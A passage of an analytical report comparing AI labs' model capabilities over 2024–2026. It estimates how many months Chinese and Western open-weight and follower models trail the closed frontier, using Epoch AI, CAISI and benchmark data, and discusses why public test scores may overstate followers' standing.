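Estimates for the most recent months also tend to change later, because new models take time to collect enough test results for an ECI score. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, since models such as gpt-oss-120b had no score yet and were likely to improve on DeepSeek's best. gpt-oss-120b later scored slightly below the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. But Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, which was released in July 2025 and also had no score in October, scored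 almost four points above R1, so the gap had been smaller than it looked, as Epoch AI had warned.

### CAISI's assessments of four Chinese models

CAISI runs its own tests, so its results are a useful check on these averages. It did not estimate the lag in months in its first two assessments. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. In the announcement, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". Only eight months earlier, many people had taken the release of DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that the American lead was gone.

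In December 2025 CAISI judged that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had been the most capable Chinese model when it was released the month before, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.8% for V3.1 and 66.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 had come out five and a half months before Kimi K2 Thinking, so the lag in software engineering was longer than that. On OTIS-AIME, a mathematics test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84.3% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%, so a single figure in months would have hidden the difference between the two subjects.

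CAISI first estimated the lag in months on 1 May 2026, when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It added that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly that much. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found a lag of 2.2 months, the shortest in that record. CAISI's estimate is harder to dismiss as based on cherry-picked tests, because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included tests that DeepSeek had not reported and two whose questions are not public. For this one model, the choice of tests changed the lag by a factor of almost four. A later section covers whether public tests favour followers.

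In July 2026 CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, an apparent gain of two months for China since the spring, but at least some of the gain probably came from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were scored on eight of the same benchmarks, and on seven of them their results were within about two percentage points of each other. On PortBench, the private programming test, DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead, by 43.8% to 41.7%. GLM-5.2 did clearly better only on the hacking challenges, with 39% to DeepSeek's estimated 32%. CAISI had also stopped using the visual puzzles on which DeepSeek's model had done badly.

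### Kimi K3 and the second half of 2026

Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the largest open model so far at 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The article *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* described it as the closest that open models had come to the state of the art since Llama 3 in 2024. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* ranked it third in peak performance, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

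In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz was more reserved, putting the model at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. He expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and noted that its preliminary, unofficial ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Kimi K3 was still a large step for open-weight models because Moonshot's previous model was a few months old and much smaller.

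In September Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, published a new version of its report on open-source AI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, and found a lag of about 4.4 months. This estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on either of the two big indexes. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

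In the most recent measurements, Raschka found gaps of 64 and 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro (see the first section). He also found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model according to Amazon's figures, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

The table compares these estimates. Some rows have no figure because CAISI made a general comparison but did not convert it into months.

| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
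|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, one benchmark at a time | About a year; 6 to 20 months by benchmark |
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 and US models, 19 benchmarks | No figure; behind on almost all |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2023, average over ECI levels | 3 months (interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking and US models | No figure; below Opus 4 (5.5 months older) on software engineering |
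| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023, average over days | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, trend lines for each country | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, average over 1 January to 28 May | 4 months, or 6 under a strict rule |
| 17 June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 at release, Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
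| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, most similar US model | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, personal judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed models, METR time horizons | 4.4 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, a forecast without a stated method | Up to 9 months |
| 4 November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, Progress Index | 64 days |
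| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | The same model, 29 days later | 93 days |

### Why the lag rises and falls like a saw blade

A lag measured in months drops when a follower releases a sufficiently better model, then grows by one day every day until the next such release, so its graph looks like a sawtooth. The next table follows the best open-weight model through ten months of releases, using the scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. Throughout, the lag is counted from the day a closed model first scored higher than the best open-weight one.

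| Period | Best open-weight model | Clock starts with | Lag on first day | Lag on last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 to 26 January 2026 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, then DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | 3.3 months | 9.4 months |
| 27 January to 19 April 2026 | Kimi K2.5, then GLM-5.1 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 8.4 months |
| 20 April to 28 May 2026 (end of data) | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 6.3 months |

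The lag was 3.3 months in late July 2025, almost three times as long on 26 January 2026, and 5.7 months a day later. All three readings are correct, but comparing only two of them could suggest that followers were either falling far behind or catching up.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1 both improved on earlier open-weight models, but neither shortened the measured lag. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 but needed more than 147.3 to pass o3, and GLM-5.1 narrowly missed GPT-5 (see the previous section). Under a strict rule, a useful improvement may leave the lag unchanged, while a slightly larger one removes several months.

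The gap in points also follows a saw-tooth pattern, rising when closed laboratories release stronger models. On 19 April 2026, GLM-5.1 was 7.8 points behind the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 reduced the gap to 6.1 the next day. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap returned to 7.8. The lag in months did not change with that release, because it depends on when the frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level, which was in November 2025. A new closed model affects the lag in months only later, when it becomes the one that a follower has to beat.

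This explains part of the spread in the table of estimates. yaroslavvb and Raschka's first figure give the lag at release, which is the bottom of a tooth, and Epoch AI's averages over days fall in the middle. The time a follower takes to overtake a given closed model is the tip of a tooth, and CAISI gets a number close to the tip by naming the older American model that a Chinese model resembles. Comparing the two-month figures of 2026 with the 14 or 16 months for GPT-4 therefore sets the bottom of one tooth against the tip of another.

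### Has anything closed since DeepSeek-R1?

The fairest comparison over the whole period is how long each frontier model stayed ahead of every open-weight model. GPT-4 stayed ahead for 16 months, or 14 if DeepSeek-V2's near-match counts. o1-preview stayed ahead for 4.3 months, until R1. On the ECI, o3 stayed ahead for 9.4 months and GPT-5 for 8.4.

Taken literally, these waits mean that the gap narrowed sharply until January 2025 and has widened since. The narrowing holds up under different methods, but the widening may not. In July 2025 Qwen3-235B Thinking was only 1.5 points below o3, well within the uncertainty of both scores, so an analyst who allowed some tolerance would say that o3 was matched after 3.3 months. No reasonable tolerance would reduce the wait for GPT-4 to four months.

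The fall also looks smaller in points than in months. In early November 2023 the Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B, one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, which scored 8.6 points below GPT-4. The gap was close to zero in the summer of 2024 and below 2 points in July 2025, but it averaged 8 points in the first five months of 2026. Followers were thus about as far behind in capability in early 2026 as in late 2023, but the frontier had begun to move faster, so the same gap corresponded to fewer months.

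The evidence that the gap kept closing after January 2025 comes mostly from the Intelligence Index, where yaroslavvb measured lags of about 2 to 3.5 months at release for recent models. Doubleword's *Prediction*, an AI vendor's analysis of 18 series of benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, which also publishes the index, found an average lag of just under five months with an almost completely flat trend. The lag of open models had shrunk from 15 months to one or two on the coding index but had grown moderately on most of the other tests. The post's full title predicted that somebody would release a frontier open-source model on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

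If Doubleword is right, an index will show followers catching up only if it gives coding a large weight. Earlier in 2026, the newsletter Interconnects similarly noted that an average can hide one test on which a model does dramatically worse. Its author thought it more likely that the Intelligence Index had become "a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier" than that open models were closer than ever.

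Open-weight models have moved closer to the most capable proprietary systems since 2023, but neither Epoch AI nor CAISI has found a decline in the gap since January 2025 that a change of tests or rules could not explain. Epoch AI writes in its overview of its work on open-weight models that they "are getting closer to matching the most capable proprietary systems", but its own estimates of the average gap, three months and then four, do not show it narrowing.

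Cloutier and colleagues argue that hardly anybody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. This is compatible with a constant lag, because a follower that stays five months behind still passes each threshold of usefulness five months after the leader. Coding agents passed an important threshold in 2026, which may explain why many people thought open-weight models were catching up that summer even though the measured lag was no shorter.

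### Is the gap widening again?

By November 2026, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, up from three to six months in September. It named two causes, which a later section examines: tighter controls on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and stronger defences against distillation. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) described a narrowing gap, though both articles are about the same Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

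Tom's Hardware gives no source or calculation for the nine-month figure, which it presents as a possible outcome if the restrictions remain effective. It also cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure of that size in Epoch AI's list of findings is for cyber capability, so Tom's Hardware may have mistaken it for a measure of general intelligence. If so, the article's only measurement of the general gap is the 18 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index.

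An 18-point gap is large for that index, judging by the other gaps reported during the year. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the gap at 6 points on 30 April. It was 9 points in yaroslavvb's June data, and Mozilla reported 3 at the start of September. After the 18 points in November, EconoTimes reported 11 to 12 in December.

These numbers are not comparable over time because Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April, but GLM-5.2, which replaced it as the leading open-weight model, scored only 51 in June. Tom's Hardware reports another change in the weeks before its article, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The same Chinese model trails by 18 points in one article and by 11 or 12 in the other, either because Artificial Analysis rescored the models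 between the two articles or because the articles compared it with different closed models.

Still, the score gap probably widened in the autumn. Claude Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model that was then only about two months old. The closed frontier must have risen quickly after that model's release, which fits Mowshowitz's remark in July that the months were "denser now". EconoTimes emphasised the short lag in months and Tom's Hardware emphasised the large gap in points, which is how they reached opposite conclusions.

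Whether the large gap in points becomes a long lag in months depends on what the followers release next. The lag follows a saw-tooth pattern, growing by a day for every day that no better open-weight model appears, so release delays lengthen it. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai had allegedly pushed back its releases for lack of chips.

Raschka counts the lag from the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so it would reach nine months at the beginning of June 2027 only if nobody released a better open-weight model before then. Under the strict rule on the ECI, the lag had already exceeded nine months in January 2026, a day before Kimi K2.5 cut it to less than six. A single reading of nine months would therefore be weak evidence that followers are falling further behind. Several consecutive releases that each left a longer lag than the last, measured on one unchanged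 index, would be much stronger evidence.

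## How far behind are the Western followers?

The Western companies xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and Nvidia rarely appear in the debate about the lag. In Epoch AI's data for 1 September 2026, xAI and Meta were about six months behind the frontier when they released their latest models. Nvidia and Mistral were more than a year behind, and Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere had no recent score.

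The table gives each company's best model on the ECI. Each lag starts on the first day any company had released a model that scored at least as high, with no allowance for statistical error. The record on 1 September was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June.

| Company | Best model with a score | Released | ECI | Lag at release | Lag on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.2 months | 6.8 months |
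| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155.2 | 5.9 months | 6.8 months |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | 143.1 | 14.1 months | 17.1 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | 142.5 | 16.3 months | 20.5 months |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 12 December 2024 | 131.0 | 3.0 months | No current score |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | 3 December 2024 | 123.9 | 20.7 months | No current score |
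| Cohere | None | | | | |

Some of these lags depend on tiny differences in score. Grok 4.6 scored 0.07 points less than GPT-5.3 Codex, and a slightly higher score would have cut its lag to 5.3 months. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 0.09 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro, and a slightly lower score would have raised its lag to 7.8 months. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored just below o1, which added more than three months to its lag. Reasonable estimates are five to eight months for xAI and Meta and 13 to 16 months for Mistral.

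A blank in the table means only that there is no score. Epoch AI concentrates on models that could plausibly be at the frontier, and if one of them has no score, Epoch AI is most likely still collecting enough benchmark results. The absence of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, is therefore weak evidence that its models are well below the frontier, and it doesn't show how far below. Microsoft's Phi-4 was only three months behind when it came out, and for two weeks it was the best open-weight model on the index. Counting from Phi-4 to September 2026 would give Microsoft a lag of almost two years, and the same calculation would give Amazon three and a half, but both figures would mostly reflect missing data.

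The Western followers were no closer to the frontier than the Chinese ones at that date. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max 156.4, both above Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Even Google was a follower by this measure, as its best-scoring model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1 and trailed the frontier by 5.3 months.

### From one release to the next

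An estimate using data up to February 2026 converted each laboratory's ECI scores into months by assuming that the frontier rises steadily, at about 15 points a year. It put xAI between 1.0 and 11.5 months behind, depending on the date. The lag was longest in April 2025, just before Grok 3 entered the data, and shortest in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. Part of the 11.5 months comes from how Epoch AI dates models. It records that xAI published Grok 3's smaller sibling on 19 February 2025 but dates the version it tested to 9 April, so the estimated lag kept growing for about seven weeks after the Grok 3 family had appeared.

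Newer data fall within that range. On Epoch AI's September trend line, xAI was 1.7 months behind when it released Grok 4. Its longest lag since then was 9.3 months, on 7 July 2026.

The same estimate put Meta between 5.0 and 19.5 months behind and Mistral between 4.6 and 17.8. Both had their shortest lag in July 2024 and their longest in February 2026, when the data ended. Neither released a better model until April, so both lags kept growing for another two months.

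The next table applies the first table's rule to successive models from the three companies, using the September scores. The last column gives the longest lag the company reached before its next listed model or, for its latest model, the lag on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | Points below the record | Lag at release (months) | Longest lag afterwards (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **xAI** | | | | |
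| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| **Meta** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 18.8 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
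| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| **Mistral** | | | | |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 (update) | November 2024 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 19.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 20.5 |

xAI released three models in a row that were about three months behind, and then two that were more than six months behind. Grok 4 was the closest it came to the frontier. Epoch AI's May scores put it a fraction above o3, but the September scores put it a fraction below, and o3-pro, from June 2025, is above both. xAI may therefore have been a follower even in July 2025.

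Delays caused much of the long wait between releases. Musk had told investors that Grok 5 would arrive in the first three months of 2026 and be the smartest AI in the world by a wide margin. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reports that by June nobody outside the company knew when it would appear. In July the company, by then part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 instead. Adnkronos' *Elon Musk* reports that an internal memo presented it as a competitor to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rather than to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release.

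Whether Grok 4.5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 depends on the index. On the ECI, it scored 153.9, well below Opus 4.8 (157.7) and GPT-5.5 (158.7). On the Intelligence Index, it scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 55, while Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives Opus 4.8 a score of 56. Grok 4.5 was roughly two and a half months behind on the Intelligence Index and 6.9 months behind on the ECI.

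One reason for the difference is that the ECI includes OpenAI's expensive "Pro" models. Grok 4.5's ECI lag is measured from GPT-5.2 Pro, and would be five months without that model. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta is an example of how quickly a follower's position can change. Its Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed, and Mark Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work. According to Japan Today's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026), he put Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often at great expense. Yann LeCun left after leading Meta's AI laboratory for 12 years. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the new unit spent nine months rebuilding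 its software and training methods from scratch. It released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026.

Epoch AI's May table gave Muse Spark 155.11 points when the record was 157.73. That gap of 2.6 points is about two months of progress at 14 points a year, and counting from the first model to reach Muse Spark's score also gives two months. The September table lowered Muse Spark's score to 152.56 and raised the record from that time, held by GPT-5.4 Pro, to 158.55, which widened the gap to 6.0 points and the lag to 4.6 months. The May scores had also left open whether Meta was a follower that month. It almost certainly was, because the two models' September ranges barely overlap and neither includes the other model's score.

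Even with the lower score, Muse Spark's release cut Meta's lag from 18.8 months on 7 April to 4.6 months a day later. Most of the 18.8 months had built up because Meta released nothing better than Llama 4 Maverick for a year. Maverick was 6.8 months behind at release, about as far behind as Muse Spark 1.1 was fifteen months later. The score gap is better evidence that Meta's models improved relative to the frontier, because it fell from 11.6 points at Llama 4's release to 6.0 at Muse Spark's. By both measures, Meta was still further behind than in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B trailed by one point and one month.

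Whether Meta then gained on the leader also depends on the index. On the ECI, Meta gained 2.6 points between April and August while the record rose by 3.9, so it fell slightly further behind. On the Intelligence Index, Meta was steadily catching up. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gives 43 points to the April model, 51 to Muse Spark 1.1 and 54 to Muse Spark 1.2, compared with 61 for the leader at the time, Claude Opus 5. Meta was then tied with xAI for third place among American laboratories. Muse Spark 1.3 followed in early September. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the public version at 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released a day earlier. On this index, Meta's lag at release fell from about four months for Muse Spark 1.1 to three and a half for 1.2 and under three for 1.3.

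Meta may have improved most in the areas that the Intelligence Index weights heavily. Artificial Analysis attributes much of the gain in each version to *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Muse Spark 1.1 also more than quadrupled its predecessor's score on AA-Omniscience, a component test that measures how often a model makes things up, but mainly by declining to answer more often rather than by getting more answers right (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

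Meta's position in late 2026 is harder to establish. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3, in its strongest setting, a score of 62 in September and 37 on a later page, because the tests had changed again. If the 37 comes from the same edition as Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47, Tom's Hardware's late-November ranking, which put Meta above Kimi, either refers to a newer Meta model or is wrong. The September ECI table cannot resolve this because Muse Spark 1.3 is too recent to appear in it.

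In October Meta also returned to open weights. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) does not by itself show how the model compares with the frontier. The name of an image file on the page suggests that the model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2. If it scores the same, it was about eight months behind the ECI frontier when Meta published the weights, two months further behind than Muse Spark 1.2 was when customers could first use it.

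### Amazon and Mistral

Amazon seemed even further behind than Meta. Nova Pro, its last model with an ECI score, came out in December 2024 and scored below GPT-4, which was by then almost 21 months old. But Nova Pro's uncertainty range is unusually wide, from 111 to 127, and just includes GPT-4's score. Two years later Amazon released Ergo. Raschka's count, as summarised in Japanese by HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, put it 175 days (5.7 months) behind at release. That counts from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so Ergo presumably scored higher than every closed model before Fable 5.

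Raschka's figure of 175 days for Ergo is based on the Progress Index, so it isn't directly comparable with the ECI lags in the tables. His lags tend to be shorter. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on his count and 133 on the ECI, so Ergo's ECI lag could well be longer than six months. Even on his count, Ergo is near the top of the range of two to six months he found for most major open-weight models.

Most of the other evidence about Ergo comes from Amazon. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that Ergo's strongest results are on Amazon's internal benchmark and that Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on three public ones. On the internal benchmark, Ergo trails the newest closed models but beats GPT-5.5, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. GPT-5.5 was seven months old, which fits a lag of roughly half a year.

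Like Meta, Amazon made its jump after a reorganisation. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that the company built Ergo in about six months, after merging its AI, chip and quantum teams into one group. These two successes are weak evidence that any large company can catch up to within half a year by reorganising, because a company that reorganised and failed might never have released its model.

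Mistral is the clearest case of a company that has stayed far behind. It was 3.5 months behind in July 2024, and each of its next three models in the table was further behind at release than the one before. In the nearly one year between Mistral Medium 3 and Mistral Medium 3.5, its score rose by 7 points while the record rose by almost 15. Its open-weight model, Mistral Large 4, has no score in the September table, so it is unclear whether Mistral is still falling further behind.

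Nvidia has too few scored models to show a trend. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra was 14 months behind the frontier at release, even though Nvidia sells the chips most of its rivals train on. Thinking Machines, a newer American company, released its first models with an ECI score in July 2026, and the better of them was 9.2 months behind.

### Does a company have a typical lag?

On 7 April 2026 Meta and Mistral were both 18.8 months behind the frontier. Each company's best model matched the frontier as it stood just before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. By the end of April both had released a new model, and Meta was about five months behind while Mistral was more than sixteen, a difference that their previous lags would not have predicted.

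A leading company's lag can swing in the same way. In the estimate that put xAI between 1.0 and 11.5 months behind, Anthropic's lag fell from its longest, 7.1 months, to its shortest, 1.2 months, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. OpenAI was 5.7 months behind in September 2024, shortly before its first reasoning models put it back in front.

The lag at release is more stable than the lag on an arbitrary day. For xAI it stayed between 2.8 and 6.9 months over five models, while its lag between releases reached ten months. Companies that release often also spend less time near their peak lag. Meta released four versions of Muse Spark in five months, and its lag on the ECI has not exceeded eight months since the first of them. For a company with a steady run of recent releases, the lag at its last few releases is therefore a reasonable guide to the lag at its next one. It is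 a poor guide for a company that has released nothing for a year, which may have given up on the frontier or may be rebuilding.

A lag can also reflect what a company chose to build. Meta called the first Muse Spark "small and fast by design" and said that a larger generation was in development. Amazon sells Ergo at a tenth of the price of the closed models it trails, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*, and describes it as a first step towards more capable models. Both companies can afford to train something bigger, so their measured lag probably overstates how long they would need to reach the frontier if they tried. Mistral's record gives no similar reason to doubt its measured lag. A safety policy based on the current lag would have treated Meta and Mistral alike on 7 April, although Meta cut its lag by fourteen months the next day.

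## How far can public test scores be trusted?

Lags calculated from public test scores are probably too short, because developers can prepare for tests they can read. Other errors make followers look weaker than they are, mostly when an evaluator runs an unfamiliar model with unsuitable software or settings.

### DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's tests

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6, then about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, then about eight months old. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests and doesn't mean that DeepSeek's scores were wrong. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, the science exam GPQA Diamond, to check that it had set the model up correctly, and got a matching result.

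CAISI used nine benchmarks in its comparison. The table gives each model's score in per cent.

| Benchmark | Subject | Public questions? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
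| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science, multiple choice | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |

Opus 4.6 was 14 to 17 points ahead of DeepSeek's model in the first three rows. In the other six rows, it was never more than 5 points ahead, and DeepSeek's model beat it on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. Someone who saw only the science and mathematics rows would reasonably agree with DeepSeek.

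PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are *held-out* benchmarks, whose questions are not public, although a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The two programming tests give the clearest comparison between public and held-out benchmarks. Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek's model by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from well-known open-source projects that anyone can look up. It led by 16 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. We would expect this difference if DeepSeek had prepared more for the public test. But secrecy can't explain the whole pattern, because DeepSeek's model was also far behind on the hacking challenges, which are public, perhaps because it was worse at hacking.

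GLM-5.2 led to a similar disagreement two months later. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it at most two months behind. CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

However, closed models can also do better on the public test than on the private one. In the same assessment, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87% on SWE-bench Verified, against 81% for GPT-5.5, but 61% on PortBench, against 78% for GPT-5.5. The two tests may measure somewhat different skills, so a low PortBench score does not prove that a developer trained on the public questions.

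### Why public scores favour followers

Benchmark questions can leak into training data accidentally, because developers collect text from the web, where people post questions and answers. A model trained on an answer can repeat it without being able to work it out. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test. The model then improves at that kind of task, but its score rises by more than its general ability.

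Much of the recent training of AI models takes place in *environments*, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check on the result. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in which a few leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new environments, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese laboratories to keep up on any test that somebody can turn into an environment.

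These practices distort the lag only if followers rely on them more than leaders do. Lambert presumes that Chinese open-weight laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the best closed models, but he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls subtle tuning to benchmarks the industry standard and adds that many companies buy data for benchmarks where they are behind. Followers are behind on more benchmarks than leaders, so buying this data probably raises followers' scores more.

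Saturated tests, on which all strong models score close to the maximum, also hide the gap. OTIS-AIME is so short that a single question is worth more than three points. On another of the mathematics tests in CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 95%, though Mythos Preview was far stronger at programming and hacking. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of 14 points across the nine benchmarks in the table above, and by 24 points when GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics tests are left out. Item response theory and the ECI limit this problem, so it matters most for simple averages and for the lists of results that developers publish with a new model.

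Models that closed laboratories have not released widely affect the score gap more directly than the lag. Mythos Preview was not generally available. It scored 57% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap, from 19 to 36 points. It does not change GLM-5.2's lag, because GLM-5.2 had not caught up with GPT-5.5 either. The lag would be longer only if a laboratory had privately reached GLM-5.2's level well before it released a model of that level.

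### Public and private benchmarks compared

The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* applies its threshold method separately to eight private benchmarks and nine public ones, with about 110 data points. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real.

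The difference between public and private benchmarks is less certain than these figures suggest. The analysts checked where the scores came from and found that only six of the 17 benchmarks, three of them private, had a single independent evaluator that tested every model under comparable conditions. Four public benchmarks relied largely on scores submitted by developers or other users. On Humanity's Last Exam, another public benchmark, every open-weight model that set a new record did so with a self-reported score. Developers usually report scores obtained under favourable settings, which would make the lag on public benchmarks look shorter than it is.

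Four of the eight private benchmarks, the FrontierMath and ARC tests, have the opposite problem. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Anyone who tests a closed model on the ARC puzzles sends them to the model's developer through its interface. If this access has helped closed models, they passed the thresholds too early and the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long.

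The private and public tests also differ in subject. The analysts found a larger gap on reasoning tests than on other kinds, but all three reasoning tests were private, so the analysts could not separate the effect of subject from the effect of secrecy.

Results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggest that the gap depends a good deal on the subject tested. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the model took first place on Arena's public coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026. Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026) collects results from Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests using the same software for every model. On the overall Vals Index, Kimi K3 scored 74.7%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5 (75.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (74.8%). It also came within 0.2 points of Fable 5 at extracting answers from long credit agreements, which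 Gradient describes as private documents. But it scored 44% on legal research, compared with 55% for Opus 5, and ranked 18th in medical coding and 33rd in mortgage tax, both of which Opus 5 led.

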